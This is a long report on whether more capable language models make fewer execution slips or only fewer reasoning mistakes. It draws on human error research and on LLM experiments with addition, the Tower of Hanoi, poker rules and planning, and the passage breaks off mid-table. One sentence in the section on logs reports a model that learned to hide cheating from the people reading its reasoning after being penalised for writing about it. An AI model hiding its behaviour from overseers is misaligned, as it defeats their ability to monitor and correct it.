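# Do more capable language models make fewer slips, or only fewer reasoning mistakes?

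## Slips, lapses and mistakes, and how to recognise them in a language model

Research on human error distinguishes mistakes from slips. A person who makes a mistake has a wrong plan or belief, and would fail even if they carried out the plan perfectly. A person who makes a slip has the right plan but carries it out incorrectly. The distinction grew out of studies of kitchens, cockpits and nuclear control rooms, but it also fits language models, which are AI systems that produce text one small piece at a time. A model makes a mistake if it chooses the wrong formula for a problem, and a slip if it chooses the right formula but miscopies a digit.

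More capable models make fewer errors on most tasks, but slips and mistakes may not become rarer at the same pace. Better models might mostly reason better and still drop digits and skip steps about as often as before, or both kinds of error might decline together. An intermediate possibility, which is easy to misread, is that slips become rarer but mistakes decline faster, so slips make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

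### The distinction in people

The psychologist Donald Norman gave an early and influential account of slips in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981). He examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and defined a slip as the performance of an action "that was not what was intended". In his account of skilled action, a person forms a high-level intention, such as driving home, which activates a set of smaller routines. Each routine runs largely by itself once the situation matches its conditions. A slip occurs when the person specifies the intention too loosely, when the wrong routine becomes active or the right one fades, or when a routine runs at the wrong moment. Norman gives the example of a trip to the fish store along a route almost identical to his way home. If the routine for the detour is not active enough at the critical turning, he arrives home without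 fish. He called this a capture error because a familiar habit takes over from the intended action. He excluded errors in decision-making and problem-solving from his classification of slips.

James Reason, another psychologist, came to the subject through a slip of his own. As Darby (2014) retells it in *Error Messages*, Reason was making tea when his cat began howling for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. A lapse is forgetting a step one intended to take, such as putting water in the coffee maker, one of Norman's examples. Someone who believes that a shop closes at eight, walks there at seven as planned and finds that it closed at six has made a mistake.

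In 1990, Reason defined slips and lapses as failures in the execution or storage of an action sequence, where "storage" means holding an intention in memory until it is time to act on it. He defined mistakes as failures of judgement or inference in choosing a goal or the means to reach it. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces these definitions. Many writers use "slip" to cover lapses as well, and from here on this report does too, except where it names lapses separately.

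Slips and mistakes call for different remedies. In Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has slipped, and a physician who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake. A course in pharmacology might help the second physician but would do little for the first, who already knew the right dose. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, likewise says that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, though better design can make them less likely and the system more tolerant of them. It considers training based on good procedures the key to avoiding mistakes. NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore safety regulator, recommends checklists, independent checking and fewer interruptions to prevent slips such as writing 0.31 for 0.13. For a language model, the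 counterpart of a checklist might be a program that validates each output, and the counterpart of a course would be further training. A developer should choose between them according to which kind of error remains.

Reason tied his categories to three levels of performance that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). Skill-based behaviour follows smoothly from an intention, without conscious control. Rule-based behaviour applies a stored procedure to a familiar situation. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no stored rule fits, so the person has to state the goal explicitly and work out a plan from an understanding of how the system works. Reason placed slips at the skill level and mistakes at the other two. Rasmussen warned that the boundary between skill-based and rule-based behaviour is not sharp and shifts with a person's training and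 attention.

### The missing intention

All of these definitions depend on an intention, which researchers who study people can learn by asking. Norman's own collection contained only slips that the person or an observer had recorded immediately, and he tried to include what the person had been thinking. Researchers cannot question a language model in quite this way. A model can produce an account of what it was doing, but that account is more output from the same process and may not describe what caused the error.

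One response is to define the categories by function, without reference to a mind. An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a terminal or a browser. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows methods from aviation and industrial safety, and uses "cognitive errors" for breakdowns in how an agent observes, understands, decides or carries out an action. This approach seems right, and a model's "plan" can likewise be defined as the method that its text sets out or its instructions prescribe. But an analyst still has to infer which function broke down.

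Even if intentions were visible, calling an error a "slip" would mean little without saying which plan was right. In Norman's account, each routine can be the parent of smaller routines, so what counts as execution at one level is planning at the next. Suppose a model has to total an invoice. It correctly decides to add the items and then apply the tax, but gets the addition wrong. At the level of the invoice, this is a slip. At the level of the addition, it may be a slip (a forgotten carry) or a mistake (a faulty procedure for carrying).

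### Three working tests

An experimenter can give a model a correct method so that it doesn't have to plan one. If the model still fails, the failure should lie in execution. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, shows how well this works in an experiment with poker-playing agents. The agents were told to compare their equity (their estimated chance of winning the hand) with the pot odds (the share of the pot they would have to pay to stay in). They were to fold if equity was lower, raise if it was more than 0.05 higher, and otherwise call. Each agent also had to write down both estimates, the rule, and its decision.

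Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, departed from the reference action in 731 of 1,928 decisions, and Wang could trace the cause of 653 of these departures. In 37.8% of the traced cases, the model badly misjudged its equity, meaning its chances in the poker hand. In 33.4%, its estimates were plausible and it restated the rule correctly, but it announced a decision that did not follow. The remaining 28.8% were borderline cases. The largest group of errors therefore came from bad estimates, which are mistakes of judgement that the supplied rule did not cover.

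The misapplied rules are also hard to classify. In one hand, the model put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, restated a rule that plainly required a raise, and then called, citing the hand's marginal strength. If its plan was to follow the rule, it failed to execute the plan, but if its plan was to call, it correctly executed a wrong plan. Wang takes the second view and treats the case as an invalid inference, not an execution error. Both readings are defensible, so the case is an example of the problem of nested plans in a real log.

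Supplying the plan may also change how often a model slips. In *Thinking is Bad*, a paper on spreadsheet errors, Panko (2008) cites writing research that found people make more errors when they must hold more in memory, as writers do when they juggle typing, the current sentence and the overall argument. If something similar is true of models, one that only has to follow instructions will slip less than one that must plan and act together, and the test will understate slips in ordinary use. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) avoids this by scoring the agent's own plans separately. Good plans with poor results then suggest a failure in execution, though the fault could equally lie with a broken tool or the model.

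Repeating a task can also help distinguish slips from mistakes. A language model normally draws each piece of text at random from weighted options, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model gets a sum wrong in 3 attempts out of 20, it evidently has a method that works, and the failures look like slips. If it gives the same wrong answer all 20 times, a false belief seems more likely.

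Whether an error repeats is weak evidence of whether it is a slip or a mistake. A habit can produce the same slip every time, and a model that is unsure between two dates and guesses will make the mistake only some of the time. In people, the predictable errors are often the slips. Reason says that errors are "not random", and he attributes about 40% of absent-minded slips to strong habits intruding on the intended action. In one of his examples, a children's game, people answer a series of questions with oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke. They are then asked what the white of an egg is called, and most answer "yolk", though they know better. Errors at the knowledge level, by contrast, are hit-and-miss and harder to predict, according to *Performance Levels and Error Types* (2012), lecture slides on Reason's scheme from King Saud University.

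Wang's poker data contain a likely example of a habitual slip. Of the 218 decisions in which Claude Haiku misapplied its own correctly stated rule, 99.5% erred towards caution. If the model had been unable to compare two numbers, it would have erred in both directions. When Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so the model could follow the rule more often than it did. Whether an error recurs also depends on the randomness in the model's sampling. If a user turns that down to zero, nearly every error will recur, whatever its kind. The repetition test measures how much a model's answers vary, which is only a clue to whether its plan was right.

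The remaining test is to read the log. Agents usually write down what they are about to do before they do it, so an analyst can check whether the stated step was right and whether the action matched it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) includes a category for actions that do not carry out the agent's own correct stated intent, which closely matches Norman's definition of a slip. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses another language model to compare the agent's stated intent with the command it issued. In some of the search errors in that study, the agent typed its own internal thoughts into the search box, which is unlikely to have been its plan.

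Extracting a model's decisions from free text can make slips look far more common than they are. Wang measured in two ways how often Claude Haiku's action contradicted its stated decision. A simple program that looked for phrases such as "should raise" in the model's free text found a contradiction in 26.4% of the decisions it could read. When the model had to put its decision on a separate labelled line, the figure was 0.7%. The figures differed because the program often picked up the wrong phrase when the model weighed several actions in a sentence before settling on one.

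The log may also be unreliable evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which developers penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, and the model learned to hide the behaviour. Analysts' labels for logs also do not match the psychological categories. In *Agent S* (2024), an early study of agents that operate a computer, "execution error" includes making incorrect decisions, which Norman would not call slips. Its "grounding error" is a closer match, because the reasoning is correct but the agent fails to interact accurately with a visible target. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), "execution failure" means that a tool or other action produced a runtime error, which can follow from a slip, a mistake or neither. Human raters can provide a check on the logs and labels only if they agree with one another. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy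 of Spreadsheet Errors*, gives 90% agreement as the usual goal and 70% as perhaps enough for an exploratory study.

An error is very probably a slip if it still occurs when the model is given a plan, occurs in some attempts but not others, and contradicts a correct statement in the log. If only one of these tests has been met, the error is at most "probably" a slip, and sometimes even that is too strong.

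### What "more capable" means, and what to count

"More capable" can mean three things. A model may be larger, with more of the internal numbers that developers adjust during training. It may belong to a newer generation, which usually means that its size, training data and training methods have all changed. Or its developers may have trained it to write out its reasoning before it answers, as in what people often call a thinking model. There is no reason to expect all three to have the same effect on slips. Written reasoning, for instance, gives a model a chance to notice that it has dropped a digit, but it also adds hundreds of lines where that error could occur. A finding about larger models is therefore weak evidence about newer models, and weaker still about thinking models.

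The other thing to settle is the quantity. The rate of slips is how often they occur per task or per step. Their share is the fraction of all errors that are slips. Take an earlier and a later model with the following invented results:

| | Mistakes per 100 tasks | Slips per 100 tasks | Slips as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Later model | 10 | 10 | 50% |

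The later model makes half as many slips as the earlier one, but slips account for a 50% larger share of its failures because its other failures fell even more. Someone who studies only the later model's failures will find many slips among them, and may well conclude that the model has become careless.

In people too, a type of error can make up a large share of all errors yet have a low rate per opportunity. *Human Error Types*, an aviation safety reference article, puts 61% of human errors at Rasmussen's skill level, 27% at the rule level and 11% at the knowledge level. The order reverses when errors are counted per opportunity, because people perform routine acts far more often than they solve problems. Wang's second model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, is a thinking model, and misapplied rules accounted for only 8% of its traceable errors, against a third of Claude Haiku's. This difference in share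 does not by itself establish that the thinking model misapplied rules less often, because a larger number of other errors would also lower the share.

The share of each error type also depends on when errors are counted. Panko describes a 1984 study by the psychologist Carl Martin Allwood, who watched students solve mathematical problems and recorded 327 errors. Six in ten were execution errors, such as a wrong calculation, but the students corrected 83% of these as they worked, so execution errors made up only 29% of the errors left in the final answers. Skipped steps, which are lapses, were only 9% of the errors made, but the students caught none of them, so they also made up 29% of the errors left.

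### Slips that mistakes hide

A wrong plan can hide a slip. Suppose a model chooses the wrong method for a long calculation and also drops a digit. The answer would have been wrong anyway, so an examiner will record the wrong method and probably never look for the dropped digit. The dropped digit is still a slip under Reason's 1990 definition, which includes failures of execution whether or not the plan was adequate, but the examiner's count will not include it.

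The size of this effect is easy to work out. Let m be the chance that a task contains a mistake and s the chance that it contains a slip in Reason's sense, and assume that the two are independent. If an observer can see a slip only when the plan was right, the observer will see slips in a fraction (1 − m)s of all tasks. Now hold s fixed at 0.2 and let the model's planning improve, so that m falls from 0.6 to 0.2:

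- Before the improvement, observed slips are 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8% of tasks.
- After it, observed slips are 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, or 16% of tasks.

Observed slips have doubled from 8 to 16 per 100 tasks, although the model's true chance of a slip is no higher than before. Their share of failed tasks has risen even more steeply, from about 12% (8 of 68) to 44% (16 of 36). Observed slips would decline only if the true chance of a slip fell below 0.1, so a model could nearly halve that chance and still appear to slip more often.

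One correction is to count slips only among the tasks where the plan was right. In the example, that gives 8 out of 40 before and 16 out of 80 after, which is 20% both times, the correct result. With real tasks, however, the 40 that the earlier model planned correctly were presumably the easier ones, and the later model's additional 40 are harder and probably longer, with more places to slip. Comparing the models only on tasks that both planned correctly avoids this problem, but it leaves out the harder tasks that only the later model can plan.

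Even with a perfect plan, a longer task is more likely to contain a slip. If each step has a chance p of a slip, and slips are independent and uncorrected, the chance of at least one slip in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Panko does the same calculation for errors in spreadsheet formulas. With 95% accuracy per formula, a sheet of 10 formulas has a 40.1% chance of containing an error. With 99.5% accuracy, a sheet of 100 formulas has a 39.4% chance, so making the sheet ten times longer almost cancels the benefit of a tenfold lower error rate. At 500 formulas with the same accuracy, the chance is about 92%. People tend to give longer tasks to models that can handle them, so the number of slips per task can rise even if the rate per step falls.

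## Adding numbers from a list: errors when the plan is supplied

In Wang's poker experiment, the model had a rule to follow but still had to estimate its own chances, and bad estimates caused the largest group of errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner test, which uses simple addition and leaves nothing to estimate. The model first receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the experimenters name one or more of the words. The model has to look up their values, add them to a running total that starts at zero, and reply with only the new total.

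In the paper's sample conversation, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the right reply to that pair is 57. The next two words, "doubt" and "cable", are worth −64 and −32, which brings the running total to −39. The list of words serves as the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge needed, so a wrong total should come from a failure in execution.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

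Step accuracy is the probability that a model carries out a single step correctly. As in Panko's spreadsheet calculation, suppose that it has the same value p at every step and that errors are independent and uncorrected. The chance of completing H steps without an error is then pᴴ. To find the length at which this chance falls to a chosen success rate s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms of both sides:

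H = ln(s) / ln(p)

This is the horizon length. With s at 50%, it grows as follows:

| Step accuracy | Horizon length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 steps |
| 0.99 | about 69 steps |
| 0.999 | about 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | about 6,930 steps |

When p is close to 1, the formula is approximately 0.69 / (1 − p), so a tenfold cut in the error rate makes the horizon ten times longer. On a test of short questions, the same cut can look like a trivial gain, such as a rise from 99% to 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues argue that such tests therefore give a false impression of slowing progress. If the errors in the adding task are slips, a longer horizon means a lower slip rate per step. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the same 50% threshold for its time horizons but measures them in human working time.

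### Larger models keep the total for longer

Sinha and colleagues tested two families of models, Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. They gave the models one word per turn and allowed no written reasoning. All the models except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but they did much worse over a longer run. Even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, more than half of the runs had an error within 15 turns. By the formula, its average step accuracy was at most about 95.5%.

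The first step is a little easier than the others, though. The total starts at zero, so the correct first reply is just the value of the word, with no addition needed. Near-perfect accuracy on the first step shows that a model can look up values in the dictionary, but not that it can update a total.

The researchers therefore tested the parts of the task separately. Models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. The full task, which combined looking up values with keeping the total, was harder still. Models seem to struggle most with keeping track of the total while doing something else. Similarly, Panko cites a finding that people make more errors when they have more to hold in memory.

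Within both families, larger models had longer horizons, and the gains did not appear to shrink over the sizes tested. The researchers chose not to fit a mathematical law to the trend because they had at most four sizes per family. Greater knowledge probably doesn't explain the gains, since every model was given the dictionary. The researchers suggest that larger models may contain redundant internal circuits whose errors partly cancel out. But when they tried to imitate this redundancy by sampling several answers from Gemma 3 12B and taking the most common one, accuracy improved only slightly.

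Sinha and colleagues also marked a reply as wrong if it broke the required format, which happened in roughly a tenth of cases. Qwen3-8B broke the format more often than the other models because it wrote calculations such as "39 + 51 = 90" in a space reserved for the total, so its score is a poor measure of its arithmetic slips.

The result supports the claim that larger models make fewer slips, at least on this task. It can't show whether slips make up a growing share of errors, because supplying the plan removes nearly all opportunities for reasoning mistakes.

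### Self-conditioning

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, but in the experiment it fell as the conversation went on. The researchers judged each update against the model's own previous total, so the fall was not a result of one wrong total making all the later ones wrong. A model that replied 50 instead of 57, and then correctly subtracted 96 to reach −46, got credit for the second turn.

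One possible cause was the length of the conversation, since models often do worse when they have more text to process. Another was self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to err after its own earlier errors appear in its context. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, chose what fraction would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A drop in accuracy after an error-free history would be due to length, and any further drop after a history of the same length with more errors would be due to self-conditioning.

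Both effects appeared, but model size helped with only one of them. After an error-free history, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. But these models still became less accurate as the researchers put more errors into the history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a by-product of training, because a language model learns to produce likely continuations, and a long series of wrong totals makes another wrong total likely.

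Self-conditioning cannot have shortened the horizons in the size comparison, because a run counts towards the horizon only until its first error, and until then the model has no errors of its own to condition on. So larger models do seem to make fewer slips that aren't caused by earlier ones, but increasing size does not fix the tendency of one slip to lead to more.

The Qwen3 models lost this tendency when the researchers switched on thinking. Their accuracy at turn 100 remained stable even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. There are two plausible reasons. Thinking models are trained with rewards for correct results, which may make them less likely to continue whatever pattern the text contains. The software also deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may approach each turn afresh. The second explanation has some support, because non-thinking models also improved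 when the researchers showed them only the most recent turns. Showing only recent turns suits a running total, where only the latest figure matters, but would fail on a task that depends on something said much earlier.

Two simpler remedies worked less well. Gemma 3 models prompted to write out their reasoning, without special training, still conditioned on their errors. Asking models to recheck the total each turn helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but those models then ran out of room for text. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

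### Hundreds of additions in a single reply

In another version of the test, the model received all the words at once and had to give only the final sum. The researchers looked for the longest list that each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, could not reach that accuracy on lists of more than six words.

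Thinking models did far better. The right-hand column below shows rough error rates calculated from the 2025 results, using the horizon formula with s = 0.8.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These rates count only the errors that the models did not correct themselves. The researchers also ran frontier models on small samples to save money. The four models come from different companies and differ in size, training and how much they reason, so we cannot tell from the table which kind of capability explains the difference in error rates. A comparison within one family is more informative. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, could add more than 100 numbers.

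### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Sinha and colleagues were partly responding to an argument about the Tower of Hanoi, a much older puzzle. It has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

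Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and other puzzles to thinking models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models solved small versions, but beyond a certain number of disks their accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. The researchers then put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. Following a method should take far less computation than finding one, so they concluded that the models are limited in their ability to follow logical steps.

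The experiment with the supplied method is good evidence that planning was not the obstacle. If the models had failed because they couldn't work out what to do, the instructions should have helped. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that the models evidently had a correct plan, because they followed it for many moves before going wrong.

A sudden collapse can also happen without any breakdown in reasoning. Each additional disk in the Tower of Hanoi slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so if the error rate per move is constant, adding a disk roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed about 81% of the time with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% as further disks are added.

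Shojaee and colleagues also found that as the puzzles approached the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, though most had plenty of room left. A constant slip rate would not produce this pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten, which a constant slip rate would produce only by chance. The models may have handled the largest puzzles differently, or stopped working out every move.

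Critics replied that the models had hit limits on output length. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They were highly accurate, though the full solution has 32,767 moves. This shows that the models could produce the method, perhaps from memory, since the program is a common textbook exercise. It does not explain why they failed to carry out the method move by move. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) set out to test one version of the objection, that a model gives up because the full answer will not fit.

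Output limits matter for very large puzzles, but they are a poor explanation for failures with eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used at most eight disks and allowed 30,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that these errors come from accumulating noise. Language models use a mechanism called attention to pick out which parts of the earlier text matter for the next token. In a long list of similar items, the model may give slight attention to the wrong ones. They assume that these small errors add up as the task gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold.

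Their formula gives accuracy in terms of the task's length c and two numbers fitted to the data. One, r, represents the basic level of noise. The other, q, is the number of independent directions in which the error can grow, and roughly corresponds to the number of plausible wrong tokens. They treat the error in each direction as a random draw from a bell curve whose width is proportional to c. Accuracy is then the probability that the combined error stays below the threshold. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

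accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

The predicted decline has a different shape from the one that a constant error rate produces. Here are the two curves, with both set to 50% accuracy at 100 steps:

| Steps | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

If noise accumulates, a model looks flawless on short tasks, then fails rather abruptly as tasks get longer. Raju and Netrapalli compared their formula with results from about 200,000 prompts on eight kinds of task, using three thinking models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1). The formula usually fitted the results well, unlike a constant error rate. If they are right, the error rates in the earlier table are only averages over lists of a certain length, and would be lower on shorter lists.

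One of the eight tasks was a ten-disk version of the Tower of Hanoi. The prompt gave a simple rule for which disk to move at each step, and the disks' labels were shuffled so that a memorised list of moves would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed, roughly along the predicted curve. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence that small random errors, rather than a failure of reasoning, caused the collapse. I put less weight on this mechanism than on the shape of the curve, because a version of the formula with slower-growing noise fitted the data about as well.

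Raju and Netrapalli's formula clearly failed in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers without a prescribed method. The model's errors followed no regular pattern, and they suspect that it used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula fitted again once the prompt prescribed a single method. So even in ordinary addition, a wrong answer may come from a poor choice of method, which is a mistake rather than a slip, unless the experimenter has fixed the method in advance.

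A different prompt also reduced the errors. When told to rewrite each number in a multiplication task as a polynomial, which in effect labels every digit with its place, Gemini 2.5 Flash outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pro was the better model on all eight tasks but had an ordinary prompt here. On this task, changing how the work was laid out helped more than using a more capable model.

### A million moves without an error

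*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a much longer version of the same puzzle, with 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves. Its system uses a small non-thinking model, GPT-4.1 mini, and makes a new call to it for every move. Each call contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model must return the next move and the resulting position. Because no call includes a long history, the model has no earlier errors to condition on.

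Before the full attempt, the researchers estimated how often various models got a single move wrong. The error rates differed between models but did not rise with the number of disks. Among the commercial models, the thinking model o3-mini had the lowest rate, but small non-thinking models came close. GPT-4.1 mini got about one move in 1,000 wrong when its replies were of normal length. That rate would be excellent on most tests, but over a million moves it would mean about a thousand errors.

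The remedy was a vote on every move. The system keeps asking for answers until one of them is ahead of all the others by k votes. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), and the attempts are independent. The correct move then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.999 and a move needs a lead of two votes to be chosen, the wrong move is chosen about once in a million moves, which gives a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces this to about once in a billion and raises the chance of finishing without an error to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

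The calculation depends on errors being independent. To check this, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move was wrong in both runs. These errors pass two of the tests for a slip, because the model had the right plan and usually succeeded when it tried again.

A few moves were much more error-prone than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. To limit such cases, the system discarded any reply that had the wrong format or was longer than 750 tokens. Replies over about 700 tokens were wrong about a tenth of the time, often because the model had started to reason in circles.

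### A slip, or a limit on unwritten calculation?

Voting worked extremely well for Meyerson and colleagues but did little for Sinha and colleagues. It can help only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. GPT-4.1 mini could write a few hundred tokens before giving a move, while Gemma 3 had to state its total immediately. Some of Gemma's wrong totals may therefore have come from sums it could not do reliably without writing anything first.

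A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. Writing out its reasoning gives it more computation and a place to store intermediate results. A model that has to add twenty numbers and reply with only the total has neither. Few people would call it a slip if a person who understood addition perfectly failed to add twenty numbers in their head.

The failures on lists of more than six words look like this kind of limit. They affected even the largest models, and models could handle much longer lists when they reasoned in writing. Sinha and colleagues found a starker case with 2 × 2 matrices (small grids of numbers). No model could multiply even two of them without written reasoning, but thinking models could multiply many more. A slip is a failure at something one can normally do, so an error that occurs nearly every time is hard to count as a slip.

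It is less clear whether the errors in the version with one word per turn are slips. Each reply requires only one lookup and one addition, and the models were almost perfect at each separately, so their failures do look like slips under load. But the trends were much the same when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' sampling, so random word choice does not cause the errors. The models also wrote only their totals, so there is no record of their steps to check. Of the three tests for a slip, these errors clearly pass only the first, which makes them "probably" slips at best. *LEAD* (2026) uses a better format, in which models solving puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi write down both the move and the resulting position. Researchers can then distinguish a badly chosen move from a good move that the model recorded wrongly.

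A further experiment by Sinha and colleagues gives better evidence that slips become rarer with size. Models received ten words per turn and could write out their reasoning, so the amount they could calculate without writing it down limited them much less, if at all. Horizon length still increased consistently with model size.

### Newer models with a supplied sub-goal

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in a setting where the supplied plan is less detailed. Most of the analysis concerns grid puzzles such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. One model, the planner, sets a sub-goal, such as pushing a box to a particular square, and another, the actor, chooses the moves. At each handover, the planner and the actor each fill in a short form describing the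 same position, so that a program can compare their descriptions.

In 85.0% of the failed runs analysed, the planner and the actor disagreed about the position at least once. The actor departed from its sub-goal in 31.1%, and poor planning or execution ability played a part in 8.4%. A run could fall into more than one category. In one example, the actor saw a box one column to the right of where it was, pushed right twice instead of right and then up, and left the puzzle unsolvable.

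The 85.0% figure probably overstates how often disagreement caused the failure. Even when Opus 5 played both roles, its two descriptions differed at 26.5% of handovers. If disagreements were independent, about 79% of runs with five handovers would contain at least one disagreement, harmful or not.

An experiment by Li and colleagues gives better evidence of cause. When they supplied the true position to two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, disagreements fell from 61.9% of handovers to 7.3%, and the success rate rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. In a separate test with impossible sub-goals, Sol correctly handed control back to the planner only 0.4% of the time. When it also received the relevant facts about the position, it did so 94.5% of the time, so it had mostly been failing to recognise that the sub-goals were impossible.

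Whether these errors are slips again depends on whose plan counts. The actor in the Sokoban example failed to carry out the planner's sub-goal, which is a slip if the planner's plan counts. But its moves may have been reasonable given where it believed the box was. In that case, the error was a false belief, which is a mistake. Much of the trouble also came from reading images. When the researchers described the positions in text, disagreements fell from 26.5% to 9.6% of handovers for a pair of Opus 5 models, and from 41.6% to 2.5% for a pair of GPT-5.6 Sol models.

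## Easy questions that capable models still get wrong

Ordinary questions don't specify a method, so a model has to choose one and then carry it out. If it writes out its working, a reader can often see where it went wrong. In an early attempt to get models to do this, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples in the prompt, which led large models to write out their own steps before answering. Their paper, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, mainly tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The models are now obsolete, but their errors bear directly on whether larger models make fewer slips.

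### Sorting wrong answers in 2022

Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong GSM8K solutions by LaMDA 137B, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. They sorted them by what it would take to put each one right:

- In 8%, the only fault was arithmetic. In a question about thorns on rose bushes, the model wrote 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 instead of 600.
- In 16%, the reasoning in words was right but an equation contained a wrong number.
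- In 22%, one step was missing. One question asked for the total number of instructions in two recipes, one with 20 and the other with twice as many. The model worked out that the second recipe had 40 and gave 40 as its answer.
- The other 54% needed substantial rewriting, nearly always because the model had misunderstood the question.

Arithmetic errors are close to slips, a missing step is often a lapse, and a misunderstanding is a mistake. Calculation errors occurred in 42% of the wrong solutions, but were the only fault in just 8%. The other 34% also contained a more serious fault and were classified under that one, so this count makes arithmetic slips look rarer than they were.

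### One wrong solution, line by line

An invented example shows how this happens. A model has to work out the cost of seeding a lawn that measures 7 metres by 3, at £2 per square metre, and of putting edging around it at £4 per metre. It writes:

1. The area is 3 × 7 = 22 square metres.
2. The seed costs 22 × £2 = £44.
3. The edging goes all the way round, which is 7 × 3 = 21 metres.
4. The edging costs 21 × £4 = £84.
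5. The total is £44 + £84 = £128.

The right answer is £122. Line 1 contains a slip, because multiplying the sides is the correct way to find an area, but 3 × 7 is 21. The model can evidently do this multiplication, since it gets the same product right in line 3. Line 3 contains a mistake, because the model uses the area formula to find a perimeter. Its multiplication is correct, but the perimeter is 2 × (7 + 3) = 20 metres. Lines 2, 4 and 5 are correct given the lines before them.

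If each solution gets only one label, that label would probably record the misused formula and not the slip in line 1. A calculator would correct line 1 but not line 3.

### What a calculator and a larger model repaired

Wei and colleagues ran this calculator test on five models, using a program to redo the arithmetic in the models' written solutions. If this corrected an answer, the method must have been sound. The last column below, calculated from the paper's GSM8K results, divides the gain in accuracy by the accuracy with a calculator. This gives the share of correctly planned solutions that had failed because of arithmetic errors.

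| Model | Correct | Correct with calculator | Gain in points | Correct plans spoiled by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.4% | 6.9% | 2.5 | 36% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 14.3% | 17.8% | 3.5 | 20% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 46.9% | 49.6% | 2.7 | 5% |
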